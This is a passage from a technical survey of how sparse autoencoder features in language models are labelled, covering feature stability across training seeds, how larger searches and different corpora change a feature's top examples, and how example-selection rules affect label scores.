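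More recent work has compared SAEs trained from different random seeds, which set their starting weights. If a feature appears with one seed and not with others, it may be just one of several ways to divide up what the model represents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, changing only the seed. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature pointing in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable.

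The unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Their labels also did worse on a detection test, in which a language model used the label to judge whether a passage would activate the feature. Stable features were about 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to get a perfect score.

A shortage of examples is unlikely to explain most of that gap. The labelling and test passages came from a sample of 2 million tokens, in which an unstable feature of average density would fire about 3,600 times and a stable one about 8,800 times. The procedure used about 27 activating passages per feature. By the counting rule, the sample would be likely to run short only for features at least a hundred times rarer than the average unstable feature. Some unstable features may be that rare, and clustering would leave more of them short of examples, but the typical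 one had ample text.

Among labels with reasonably good scores, 39% of those for unstable features contained the word "substring", as in "the substring 'Tro' at the start of words", compared with 11% for stable features. Stable features more often received labels about phrases or grammatical roles, such as "the phrase 'no longer' and related negated continuations". GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart from the labels alone with 88% accuracy on a balanced test of 100. So if a rare feature's label describes an odd fragment of spelling, the feature may be an accident of one training run even if the label is accurate.

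This pattern may not continue down to features that fire on one token in a million. An average density of 0.18% is about one token in 560, which is common by the standards of the first table. Rare features also aren't always unstable. In Nanda's SAE, nearly all the rare features shared one encoder direction, which reappeared across seeds, although he couldn't interpret it. Stability also depends on the type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues mainly used SAEs that keep only the 64 strongest features at each token. When they instead penalised the total strength of the active features, as Bricken and colleagues had, fewer than 1% of features were unstable, but the SAE rebuilt the model's activations less accurately.

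Training the SAE on more text helps up to a point. In the main GPT-2 setup, the unstable share fell early in training and levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares Gemma 2 2B SAEs trained on different amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE, the share of features that closely matched the larger run rose from 2.2% with 5 million training tokens to 28.9% with 50 million. Scores for machine-written labels did not consistently improve with more training, so a high label score is poor evidence that a feature would reappear in another SAE.

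A researcher with a poor label can start by searching more text. If the feature fires in only three documents, the sample is too small to judge. If it fires in fifty unrelated documents and they still have nothing obvious in common, more text probably won't help. When a second SAE trained with a different seed is available, the researcher can also check it for a matching direction. This comparison uses only the SAEs' weights, so the researcher can do it before an expensive search. A rare feature found in both SAEs is a better candidate for 13 hours of computation than a feature found in only one.

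## What a larger search does to the top examples

A feature that fires on one token in 1,000 is easy to find, since it fires about 500 times in half a million tokens. A larger search still replaces most of the examples on its dashboard with stronger ones, which may come from a different kind of text.

### The top twenty as a share of all activations

Since a search finds about Np activations of a feature, a list of the top k examples shows the strongest

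k / (Np)

of them. With a density of 1 in 1,000 and twenty examples, that is 4% of the activations in a search of 0.5 million tokens, 0.42% at 4.72 million and 0.02% at 100 million. If the list allows each document only one place, the number of documents in which the feature fires takes the place of Np.

Searching many more tokens replaces most of a feature's top examples. Suppose a researcher extends a search from 4.72 million tokens to 100 million tokens of similar text. Each of the new top twenty examples is equally likely to come from any part of the 100 million tokens, so it has a 4.72% chance of coming from the part already searched. On average, the new list keeps about one of the twenty old examples. Extending a search from 0.5 million tokens to 4.72 million keeps about two. These averages are the same for any distribution of activation strengths.

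The top twenty examples cover a much larger share of a feature's activations when the feature rarely fires. Paulo and colleagues found that around 10% of the features in a 16,000-feature Gemma 2 9B SAE fired fewer than 200 times in 10 million tokens. For one of those features, a top-twenty list includes more than a tenth of the activations found in the search.

### How strong the strongest examples become

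Suppose the activation strengths follow an exponential distribution, in which the share of activations stronger than x is exp(−x/s). The scale s is also the average activation. Among n activations, the weakest averages s/n, the next is s/(n − 1) stronger on average, and so on up to the strongest, which is s above the second. Adding these gaps gives the expected maximum:

s × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ≈ s × (ln n + 0.577)

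The maximum grows with the logarithm of the number of activations, so searching ten times as many tokens raises it by about 2.3s. The twentieth-strongest activation is about 3.5s below the maximum at any search size. The table gives both values for a density of 1 in 1,000, as multiples of the feature's average activation.

| Tokens searched | Activations found | Share in the top 20 | Strongest example | Twentieth example |
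|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 500 | 4% | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| 4.72 million | 4,720 | 0.42% | 9.0 | 5.5 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 0.02% | 12.1 | 8.5 |

In the largest search, even the twentieth example is stronger than the expected maximum of the smallest.

Real features need not follow this curve. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report anecdotally in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that activation distributions often have several peaks, especially in early layers. They also scale every activation vector to length 1 before encoding it, which limits how strongly each feature can fire. If a feature's activations are spread evenly from zero to a maximum, the strongest of 500 should already reach 99.8% of that maximum. A larger search then finds more near-ties at the top, and tiny differences decide which twenty passages appear in the list.

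A heavier tail has more very strong activations, so the maximum grows faster as the search gets larger. If the share of activations above x falls as 1/x³, each tenfold increase in the size of the search multiplies the maximum by 2.15. Going from 500 activations to 100,000 would multiply it by 5.8, compared with 1.8 for the exponential tail.

A dashboard's histogram gives some idea of which case applies. With evenly spaced bins and a logarithmic vertical axis, an exponential distribution appears as a straight line. A distribution with a ceiling drops below that line, and one with a heavier tail flattens out above it.

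### A feature with two meanings

Stronger examples are a problem only if their content differs from that of the rest. For example, a hypothetical feature with a density of 1 in 1,000 fires on weather reports and chess commentary. Weather reports account for 90% of its activations and chess commentary for 10%. Activation strengths are exponentially distributed in both cases, with scale 1 for weather and scale 2 for chess, so the chess activations are twice as strong on average.

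The share of all activations that are weather reports above some strength t is 0.9 exp(−t), and the share that are chess commentary above t is 0.1 exp(−t/2). For a list of twenty drawn from n activations, the cut-off t satisfies

0.9 exp(−t) + 0.1 exp(−t/2) = 20/n.

With u = exp(−t/2), this becomes the quadratic equation 0.9u² + 0.1u = 20/n. Chess commentary's share of the list is 0.1u divided by 20/n. For 500 activations, 20/n is 0.04 and u is 0.162, so the share is 0.0162/0.04, or 41%.

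| Tokens searched | Cut-off for the top 20 | Chess share of the list | Chess passages out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 3.6 | 41% | 8 |
| 4.72 million | 6.8 | 77% | 15 |
| 100 million | 12.5 | 98% | 20 |

At half a million tokens, a reader would see both kinds of text and probably mention both in the label. At 100 million, the top twenty would contain no weather reports in about 70% of searches, where the reader would reasonably label the feature "chess commentary", which describes only a tenth of its activations. The two kinds of text have equal shares of the list at about 900,000 tokens. All the published search sizes given earlier are larger than this, except the one in *SAEDashboard*'s sample code.

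This model uses numbers chosen for convenience, and its result depends on the tails of the distributions. The next table keeps the 90:10 split and changes only the distributions.

| Distribution of strengths | Chess share at 0.5 million tokens | At 4.72 million | At 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, weather scale 1, chess scale 2 | 41% | 77% | 98% |
| Exponential, both scale 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
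| Exponential, both scale 1, with 2 added to every chess activation | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Bell curves of equal width, chess centred one standard deviation higher | 43% | 64% | 82% |
| Weather exponential with scale 1, chess spread evenly from 4 to 5 | 79% | 0% | 0% |

When the two tails are equal, as in the second row, chess commentary keeps its 10% share however large the search is, although by chance 12% of lists would contain none of it. In the third row, chess activations average 3, higher than in the first row, but their share still doesn't change with the size of the search. A higher average alone would change the share if the activations followed bell curves, but with exponential tails the share changes only when the tails fall at different rates.

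The last row shows the opposite error: a larger search can hide a meaning that a smaller one showed clearly. Chess commentary dominates the small search because it reliably activates the feature fairly strongly. But its activation has a maximum, and a search of 4.72 million tokens usually finds more than twenty weather reports that exceed it.

### Evidence that meaning changes with strength

There seems to be no published study that searches different amounts of text for the same features or neurons and compares the resulting labels. The experiment would take little compute. In one pass over 100 million tokens, researchers could save each feature's top twenty examples after 0.5 million, 4.72 million and 100 million tokens. A model could then label all three lists, and the researchers could score the labels on the same test passages. They would also need lists from several separate samples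 of the same size, because two samples of 4.72 million tokens will give somewhat different labels by chance.

Researchers have measured how a feature's meaning varies with its activation strength. If the meaning doesn't vary, a larger search should do no harm. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well text matched a feature's label, using about 1,000 activations for each of four features. It rated all the strongly activating text as highly consistent with the labels, and the match got worse as activations weakened. One of the four features responds to transport infrastructure such as tunnels, ferries and bridges, but it also activates weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

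The researchers chose those four features because their labels were straightforward, so the ratings may overstate how well labels fit features in general. The labels were also suggested by passages from each feature's top twenty, and a label written from the strongest examples should fit those examples best. The weaker fit lower down may come from related ideas or interference, as with the bridge feature. Templeton and colleagues also suggest that activation strength may reflect the model's confidence, that the SAE may have separated its features imperfectly, or that the label may be slightly wrong in a way that only shows at lower strengths. The ratings don't show which of these explanations is right.

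Sometimes a feature seems to fire on the wrong text because the test is faulty. Bricken and colleagues tested their DNA feature against a rule that looks for strings made only of the letters A, T, C and G. All ten random examples above an activation of 6 were DNA sequences, while many weaker ones failed the rule. The researchers then read a sample of passages where only the feature or only the rule fired. In all but two, the feature did indicate DNA. The rule had missed, for example, DNA sequences with spaces between the groups of letters.

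Neurons are clearer cases of top examples missing a meaning. The direction of Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature puts substantial weight on 27 of the layer's 512 neurons. But when they searched every neuron's top twenty examples for Arabic script, they found only one example that contained it. Eighteen of that neuron's other examples were in English. The neuron whose activity best tracks the Arabic feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part.

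The closest thing to a test of search size comes from image models. Raising the minimum activation that counts as evidence has much the same effect as searching more text for a fixed number of examples. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) found that changing this minimum changed the kinds of label neurons received. Earlier methods had used only the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations. La Rosa and colleagues divided each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges and labelled each range with the combination of three concepts whose marked areas in the images best overlapped the neuron's activity.

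They then inspected 128 neurons by hand. About 85% had unrelated labels somewhere in the full range, whereas an earlier study that looked only at the highest activations found 31%. One neuron's labels included windmills, closets and amusement parks at different strengths. The researchers say the ratings are subjective. The comparison is also uneven, because a neuron counted as having a single meaning only if all five of its labels were related, and five labels give more chances to fail than one.

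In their results for a ReLU network, 93% of the lowest activation ranges received generic labels, such as combinations of colours, which the method also produced for untrained networks. The figure was 37% for the second-lowest range and 1% for the third. The weakest activations therefore probably mean little, but that doesn't justify ignoring everything below the top. In the same networks, weaker activations often picked out general things such as buildings or sky, and stronger ones picked out more specific objects. If language model features behave similarly, a larger search would tend to make labels narrower even when a feature has only one broad meaning.

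Two studies disagree about neurons' highest activations. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) reports that the tokens activating a neuron become more alike in category as activation rises. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found a less orderly pattern in Llama-3.2-3B. They recorded each neuron's activations on news articles from four categories, and the activations for each category roughly followed a bell curve. In neurons that responded strongly to a category, the curves for different categories had different centres and limited overlap.

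For one such neuron, the science and technology articles near the centre of the curve were about chips and processors, while those near its upper end mixed technology with business, such as pricing plans for Wi-Fi hotspots. For another, typical business articles were about earnings and share prices, and the strongest were about database sales and chip design. In both cases, the strongest examples differed in subject from the typical ones and weren't simply clearer versions of them. However, these are a few hand-picked texts from two neurons, and neurons mix meanings more than SAE features do.

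Haider and colleagues also tested whether the ranges affect the model's behavior. They suppressed a neuron only when its value fell in the range associated with one category, and compared this with suppressing it altogether. The narrower intervention did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other categories. This is good evidence that a neuron's middle values can have a different meaning from its highest ones. If SAE features had similar bell curves, their lists of top examples would shift with search size, as in the fourth row of the table above.

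An SAE feature's strongest activations can also differ from the rest. Gao and colleagues describe a GPT-2 feature that fires on about 30% of tokens. Its strong activations all fall on the first token of a text, mostly at values between 14.6 and 14.8. Since their texts are 64 tokens long, first tokens can make up only about 5% of its activations. The rest are much weaker, fall on later tokens and have no obvious meaning. A list of the top 20 or even the top 200 examples would show only first tokens.

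Larger searches probably change some labels, especially for features that mix several kinds of text, but the evidence doesn't show how many labels would change or by how much. The size of the change depends on how often each of a feature's meanings produces very high activations, which none of these studies measured for SAE features.

### The case for reading strong activations

There are still good reasons to start with the top examples. An activation of 10 adds ten times as much to the reconstructed vector as an activation of 1. When Bricken and colleagues switched off the Arabic feature in their one-layer model, the model's predictions changed more where the feature had been more active. For deeper models, they say the argument that stronger activations have larger effects rests on conjectures and isn't conclusive.

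Experiments that force a feature to fire also support labels written from strongly activating examples. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. Holding the transport feature at five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have. Both experiments used activations well beyond any natural level, so they provide little evidence about what an ordinary activation does.

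Many weak activations may also be noise. Templeton and colleagues found that rounding small activations down to zero could make features more specific without making the SAE's reconstructions much worse. Gao and colleagues' SAEs keep only a fixed number of the strongest features at each token, which has a similar effect. Even so, a large fraction of the random activations they examined, especially for GPT-4, didn't fit a single clear meaning.

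Activation strength is also hard to interpret. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which uses SAE features to study collections of text, ignores it by default because researchers don't yet understand it well. The paper notes, however, that strength is useful for choosing the examples from which to write a label.

The argument from influence is stronger for a single activation than for the feature as a whole, because a feature may have thousands of moderate activations for each very strong one. In the invented example, chess commentary produces 10% of the activations and 18% of the total strength. Gao and colleagues use the average squared activation as a measure of a feature's importance, which gives more weight to large activations. By that measure, chess commentary's share rises to 31%, still well below its 98% share of the top twenty at 100 million tokens. The twenty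 passages on that dashboard would account for less than 0.3% of the feature's total strength.

For the real Arabic feature, the same calculation supports the label. When Bricken and colleagues weighted each activation by its strength, most of the total came from Arabic text. The top examples are a fair guide to what this feature mostly does, because other text activates it only weakly. But a reader couldn't tell this feature from the chess feature by the top examples alone, since both lists would look equally consistent.

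### What the top examples leave unexplained

A list of top examples doesn't show what a feature's ordinary activations look like, and it can't show that a kind of text is absent. Liu and colleagues note that tokens missing from a feature's Neuronpedia examples may still occur in the corpus.

How much this matters depends on what the label is for. Someone steering the model's behaviour mainly needs to know what the feature does when it is strong, while someone monitoring the model will mostly see ordinary activations. If an operator trusted the label "chess commentary" and set a monitor to raise an alert every time the invented feature fired, nine alerts in ten would be about the weather. Raising the alert threshold to an activation of 10 would make the label right for 94% of alerts, but the monitor would miss more than 99% of the feature's activations on chess commentary.

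## Which text to search

A search can find a feature's activations only on the kinds of text in its corpus, so the feature's density depends on the corpus. Suppose a feature fires on one in ten tokens of chess commentary and on nothing else. In a web corpus where chess commentary makes up one token in 10,000, the feature's density is one in 100,000, and you would need to search about 2.8 million tokens for a 95% chance of finding at least twenty activations. If chess commentary makes up one token in 100, you would need only about 28,000.

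A different corpus can also change what a feature appears to mean, even when every search finds plenty of examples.

### One neuron with three meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) compared the top examples for the same neurons across four corpora. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, and its vector for a token can depend on words to the token's right. The researchers represented each sentence by the final layer's vector at a special marker before the first word, and treated each of the vector's 768 entries as a neuron.

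They ran 624,712 sentences through the model. The table shows what the strongest examples for neuron 221 had in common in three of the four corpora. The fourth corpus was a random sample of 203,736 sentences from Wikipedia.

| Corpus | Sentences | Strongest examples for neuron 221 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | Questions about the meaning of songs |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | Historical events, in sentences that begin with a date |
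| Online novels | 198,085 | Characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Each list supports a clear label, but the three labels are unrelated. A researcher who searched only the Quora questions would have had no reason to doubt that the neuron was about songs.

To find out how common this was, the researchers had people look for a shared property, such as a subject, a phrase or a similar length, in sets of ten sentences. Some sets were the top ten for one of 25 randomly chosen neurons. Others were the top ten for one of 33 random directions, where a sentence's score is a randomly weighted sum of the 768 entries. Another 29 sets contained random sentences. Two annotators examined each set, knowing which corpus the sentences came from but not whether they were top examples or random ones.

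| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Average number of sentences fitting a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Random directions | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Random sentences | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.05 |

Annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora, after the researchers merged descriptions that meant the same thing. Some of this variety may not come from the change of corpus, because a single list can contain more than one pattern.

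### Why random directions look meaningful

Random directions did as well as neurons, which is the most troubling result. Training shapes what a neuron responds to, but a random direction is an arbitrary mixture of neurons that there is no particular reason to expect the model to use. If 82% of random directions produce a list with a clear pattern, a clear pattern in a neuron's list is no evidence that the neuron represents anything in particular.

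The large gap between 80% and the 14% for random sentences shows only that the top ten sentences resemble each other more than random sentences do, which may be for reasons unrelated to the neuron. Without the random directions, that gap would have seemed to support the neurons' labels.

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes, one of which is that each corpus is a narrow sample of English. On a two-dimensional map of the sentence vectors, the four corpora formed separate clusters, and a simple classifier could usually identify which corpus a sentence came from. The top examples from different corpora therefore come from different regions of the model's vector space, even when they activate a neuron about equally.

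Another cause is that similar sentences have similar vectors. If one question about a song has an extreme score in some direction, other questions about songs probably do too, so together they fill the list of top examples. The pattern then describes a cluster of sentences at the edge of the corpus rather than the direction itself. The researchers found that top examples were more often about as close together as neighbouring sentences when they had a clear pattern than when they did not.

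The annotators also sometimes saw patterns that weren't there. One recorded 23 patterns for 40 directions, while another recorded 40 patterns for 25.

A few unusual sentences appeared in many lists. Among the Quora questions, the 1% furthest from the rest filled 48% of top-ten places, and a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. The effect persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 10% of sentences, so these outliers don't explain all of it. Still, a dashboard program could usefully count how many features list the same passage.

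Some neurons did keep the same meaning across corpora. The researchers divided each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common across the groups. Within a single corpus, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four corpora for only 1.9% of pairs, still far more than expected by chance. Most of the trends were therefore real but limited to some of the corpora.

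Similar results appear in image models where a program chose the labels, so annotator error can't explain them. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues labelled each of 123 neurons in a scene classifier with the marked object that best matched its activity across a set of images. They did this separately with two image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. Sixty neurons received very different labels, such as "pool-table" from one collection and "horse" from the other. The label from one collection usually scored below the method's threshold on the other, which suggests that most of these neurons don't simply respond to both objects.

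Part of the difference comes from the method, whose labels were limited to objects that someone had marked in the images. Free-text labels avoid that restriction but still depend on how often each subject appears. For example, dogs had a base rate of 12% in Pascal and 0.5% in ADE20k.

### Whether SAE features have the same problem

The BERT study covered whole sentences, and Bolukbasi and colleagues left individual tokens to future work. The problem should be less severe for SAE features. A BERT neuron has a value for every sentence, so any corpus yields a top ten, even if none of the sentences are relevant. An SAE feature is zero at most tokens, so a corpus with no relevant text may produce an empty list, which a reader would notice. The coloured tokens on a dashboard also narrow down what the reader has to explain, whereas ten whole sentences can have many things in common.

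Random directions do much worse in SAEs too, at least on a different test. Paulo and colleagues built an SAE from 131,072 random directions that kept the 50 strongest at each token, then labelled its features in the usual way. The median detection score was 0.54, compared with 0.51 for randomly assigned labels and 0.74 for a trained SAE's features. Detection scores test a label on other passages, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators only judged whether a list had a pattern. Labels for random BERT directions might also have failed a detection test, and people might well see patterns in the lists from a random SAE.

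The corpus limits both. If a corpus never mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, the bridge feature's dashboard could still show a consistent list of other bridges and monuments, because the feature fires weakly on those. Liu and colleagues describe a feature whose 45 examples on Neuronpedia were dominated by the English word "the" and missed a pattern of location words in several languages.

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of SAE features across corpora in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and labelled and scored each feature separately on four corpora: the Pile, Wikipedia, GitHub code and C4 (cleaned web pages). Each sample had 320,000 tokens (10,000 sequences of 32), about a tenth of the smallest Neuronpedia search described earlier.

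The average detection score for Pythia hardly changed between corpora, ranging from 0.655 to 0.688, but the scores of individual features did change. The researchers measured reliability, which is 1 if each feature keeps the same score on every corpus and near 0 if its score on one corpus doesn't help predict its score on another. Reliability was 0.15 for Pythia and 0.41 for Apertus, both of which they class as poor. It was also poor between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text, so features specific to one kind of text probably don't fully explain the low values.

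Much of the instability was probably noise. When van der Ben and colleagues used a single corpus and drew five different sets of ten passages from each feature's top 100, reliability was just as low for Pythia, at 0.18, and lower for Apertus, at 0.07. Each detection score was also based on about twenty passages, half of them activating, so at an accuracy of 67%, chance alone would typically move a score by about 0.1.

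The study therefore doesn't show that SAE features appear to change meaning between corpora the way BERT's neurons did. The labels stayed similar by automatic measures even when their scores varied. The labels may have mostly agreed, but such measures can miss differences that would matter to a reader.

More text would reduce the noise. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive how quickly this happens when a program picks the best label from a fixed list of candidates. Suppose the score for each label is the share of activating passages that fit it. With C candidate labels and n independent activating passages, every estimated share is within

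√( ln(2C/δ) / (2n) )

of its true value, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 candidates and a probability of 95%, an error of at most 0.1 takes about 530 activating passages, and an error of at most 0.05 takes about 2,120. These are worst-case figures, and the actual errors will usually be smaller.

The "true value" in this formula is the share across all the text the sample represents. A larger sample of Quora questions better describes how neuron 221 behaves on Quora questions, but it won't bring the label any closer to the one from novels.

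### Features that never fire on one corpus

The corpus also affects how many features have any examples. Paulo and colleagues measured this for SAEs with 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B, using 10 million tokens and averaging the results across the model's layers.

| Corpus | Prompt length | Fired about 200 times or fewer | Never fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 256 tokens | 30% | 15% |
| RedPajama-v2 | 1,024 tokens | — | 5% |
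| The Pile, "uncopyrighted" version | 256 tokens | 15% | 1% |

Paulo and colleagues describe the Pile as closer to the text these SAEs were trained on. When they searched it instead of RedPajama, the number of features that never fired fell from about 20,000 per layer to about 1,300. Many of the features that never fired on RedPajama must be more common in the Pile, since a search with the same prompt length found them.

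The effect of longer prompts is less clear, because Paulo and colleagues don't state whether the 1,024-token prompts also totaled 10 million tokens. If they did, about a tenth of the features fired only when the model had more preceding text. If the number of prompts stayed the same, the search covered about 40 million tokens, and some features may have fired because there was more text to search.

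About 30% of the larger SAE's features were rarely active on RedPajama, compared with about 10% for the 16,000-feature SAE mentioned earlier. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger SAE had learned more features specific to its training data. But larger SAEs tend to have features that activate less often, which would produce a similar difference on any corpus. The Pile results partly support their explanation, since switching to the Pile halved the larger SAE's share of rarely active features. Measuring the smaller SAE on the Pile would help distinguish the two explanations.

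For features that fired often enough to label, the corpus made little difference to the scores. The median detection score was 0.74 with RedPajama and 0.76 with the Pile, so labels can score well even without the ideal corpus. The two sets of labels may not have agreed, though, because a label written from and tested on one corpus can score well even if another corpus would suggest a different label. For example, each of neuron 221's three meanings fitted its own examples.

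### Choosing a corpus

For a general-purpose dashboard, the best starting point is text similar to the SAE's training data, because the SAE learned its features from that data. Ramaswamy and colleagues give the same advice for image models. Van der Ben and colleagues studied SAEs for Pythia and Apertus, both trained on the Pile. Of 300 sampled Pythia features, 258 fired on the Pile and 215 on Wikipedia, and every feature that fired on any of the four corpora also fired on the Pile. For Apertus, however, 20 of the 264 active features fired only on the other corpora.

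If the training data isn't available, a researcher can run small samples of several corpora through the model and count how many features never fire on each. The corpus with the fewest such features is probably the closest match to the training data. The samples need to have the same number of tokens and the same prompt length, since both affect the count.

A dashboard for a specific use should also cover the text that the model will see in that use. In the previous section's example, the label "chess commentary" would be wrong for nine in ten alerts, but for only one in ten on a chess website with nine times as much chess text and a ninth as much weather text.

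For a chat assistant, this means searching conversations, as the Gemma Scope 2 dashboards do, formatted the way the assistant receives them. For a coding assistant, it means searching source code, error messages and users' questions about them. Van der Ben and colleagues included code but no chat, so their results don't show how much labels differ between web pages and conversations.

When a label has to work on several kinds of text, the dashboard should show a separate list of top examples for each. A single list drawn from all the corpora may leave most of the corpora out. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the range of a neuron's top ten activations between pairs of corpora, and the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, every top example from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than every top example from the other, so a combined top ten would have come entirely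 from one corpus.

Separate lists are easier to compare if each includes the feature's density and its strongest activation. The table shows an invented feature.

| Corpus | Density | Strongest activation | Top examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 1 in 60,000 | 11.8 | Chess commentary |
| Chats | 1 in 90,000 | 10.9 | Users planning how to respond to an employer's salary offer |
| Code | 1 in 2 million | 2.3 | Variable names that include "move" |

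The web pages alone would suggest the label "chess commentary". The chats activate the feature almost as strongly, so a broader label such as "predicting what an opponent will do" fits better, though the feature may also have two separate meanings. The code examples are much weaker and rarer, so they shouldn't influence the label much. Without the activation strengths, a reader might have looked for a label that covered all three.

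Differences between corpora are interesting only if they are larger than the differences between two separate samples of the same corpus. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend a similar check with repeated random draws. They also ask researchers to report the corpus's name, size and subject matter, as well as how many activating examples they used and how they chose them.

Running a full search of each corpus is better than dividing one search among them. Splitting 4.72 million tokens equally between four corpora leaves 1.18 million for each. A search of that size usually finds twenty examples only if the feature's density is above about one in 42,000. At the processor speed assumed earlier, four full searches of an 8-billion-parameter model would take less than an hour.

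A researcher who already suspects what a rare feature responds to can search text on that topic. For a feature that might represent maritime law, a collection of shipping contracts could provide twenty examples from far fewer tokens than a general corpus. But every passage in the collection is about shipping, so the top examples will seem to confirm the guess whatever the feature responds to. Even in broad corpora, both of Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators saw a pattern in 14% of the random sets, and almost any ten passages from a collection about one topic would have one.

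The feature's density is more informative than its examples here. If the feature fires on one token in 2,000 in shipping contracts and one in a million in general text, it is clearly connected to those contracts in some way. The researcher can then search employment contracts. If the density there is one in 2,500, the feature probably responds to contracts in general. If it is close to one in a million, maritime law is a much better guess.

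## Choosing which examples to show, and how many

A search of 4.72 million tokens finds about 4,720 activations of a feature that fires on one token in 1,000. A reader or a labelling model will see perhaps forty of them. Different ways of picking those forty can lead to different labels, even when the search and the corpus stay the same.

### What each selection rule estimates

Most dashboards lead with the passages that activate a feature most strongly. These show what kind of text produces the strongest activations, but not what share of all the feature's activations comes from such text. The list can also become less varied as the search covers more tokens.

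A random sample of the activating passages does give an estimate of how common each kind of passage is. If 14 of 20 random passages are weather reports, then weather reports probably make up between 48% and 85% of the passages that activate the feature. But 20 random picks from 4,720 passages have only an 8% chance of including any of the top 20, so they provide little information about the strongest activations. The program should sample passages rather than active tokens, since sampling tokens over-represents passages in which the feature fires many times.

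Stratified sampling divides the activations into bands by strength and takes the same number of passages from each. The bands can be equally wide or hold equal numbers of activations, and the two kinds produce very different samples. The table compares ten bands of each kind for a feature whose 4,720 activations follow the exponential distribution described earlier. It gives strengths as multiples of the feature's average activation, and the strongest is about 9.

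| Band | Equally wide bands: range | Share of activations | Equally full bands: range | Share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0 to 0.9 | 59% | 0 to 0.11 | 10% |
| Fifth | 3.6 to 4.5 | 1.6% | 0.51 to 0.69 | 10% |
| Ninth | 7.2 to 8.1 | 0.04% | 1.6 to 2.3 | 10% |
| Highest | 8.1 to 9.0 | 0.03% | 2.3 to 9.0 | 10% |

Anthropic's 2023 dashboards used equally wide bands of activation strength. If two passages were drawn from each band, half the sample would come from the strongest 1.1% of activations, and only two passages would represent the weakest 59%. The highest band would contain only one or two activations. Such a sample helps show how a feature's meaning changes with strength, but it misrepresents what the feature usually fires on.

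When each band holds a tenth of the activations, the sample has nearly the same mix as a random one, but it can't happen to consist mostly of weak passages or mostly of strong ones. The highest band now covers three-quarters of the range, so a few passages from it probably won't include any of the very strongest.

Real activations can be similarly lopsided. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) reports a median strength of 518 and a 95th percentile of 1,832 across about 80,000 cases of a feature firing on a text, all from one layer of Gemma 3 27B. Some of that spread comes from pooling features with different scales. Only 5% of the values were below 319, because the SAE sets any activation below a feature's own threshold to zero. With this kind of SAE, a band that starts at zero may be empty, so equally wide bands should start at the feature's weakest nonzero activation.

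Some rules leave out part of the activation range. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses 16 passages from above the median activation. If activation strengths are exponentially distributed, the skipped half contributes only 15% of the feature's total strength. But a meaning that occurs only at strengths below the median will never appear in the sample.

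### Comparing the rules on the same features

Paulo and colleagues tested three of these rules on an SAE with about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B. They had Llama 3.1 70B label more than 500 of the features, then tested each label on 100 activating passages (ten from each tenth of the activation distribution) and 100 non-activating ones.

They scored each label by detection and by fuzzing, which measures whether a model can use the label to tell whether tokens are marked correctly. For the embedding score, a smaller model turns the label and each passage into vectors, and the score depends on whether activating passages are more similar to the label than other passages are. The table gives median scores across features, with interquartile ranges in brackets.

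| Examples used to write the label | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.72 (0.62–0.82) | 0.73 (0.64–0.83) | 0.70 (0.58–0.80) |
| Random | 0.74 (0.62–0.84) | 0.76 (0.68–0.86) | 0.66 (0.56–0.78) |
| Stratified | 0.74 (0.64–0.85) | 0.77 (0.69–0.87) | 0.68 (0.57–0.80) |
| None (randomly assigned label) | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) | 0.51 (0.44–0.57) |

Label scores differ by at most 0.04 between the three rules, while the middle half of the features spans a range of about 0.2. A label's score therefore depends far more on the feature it describes than on the rule used to choose the examples.

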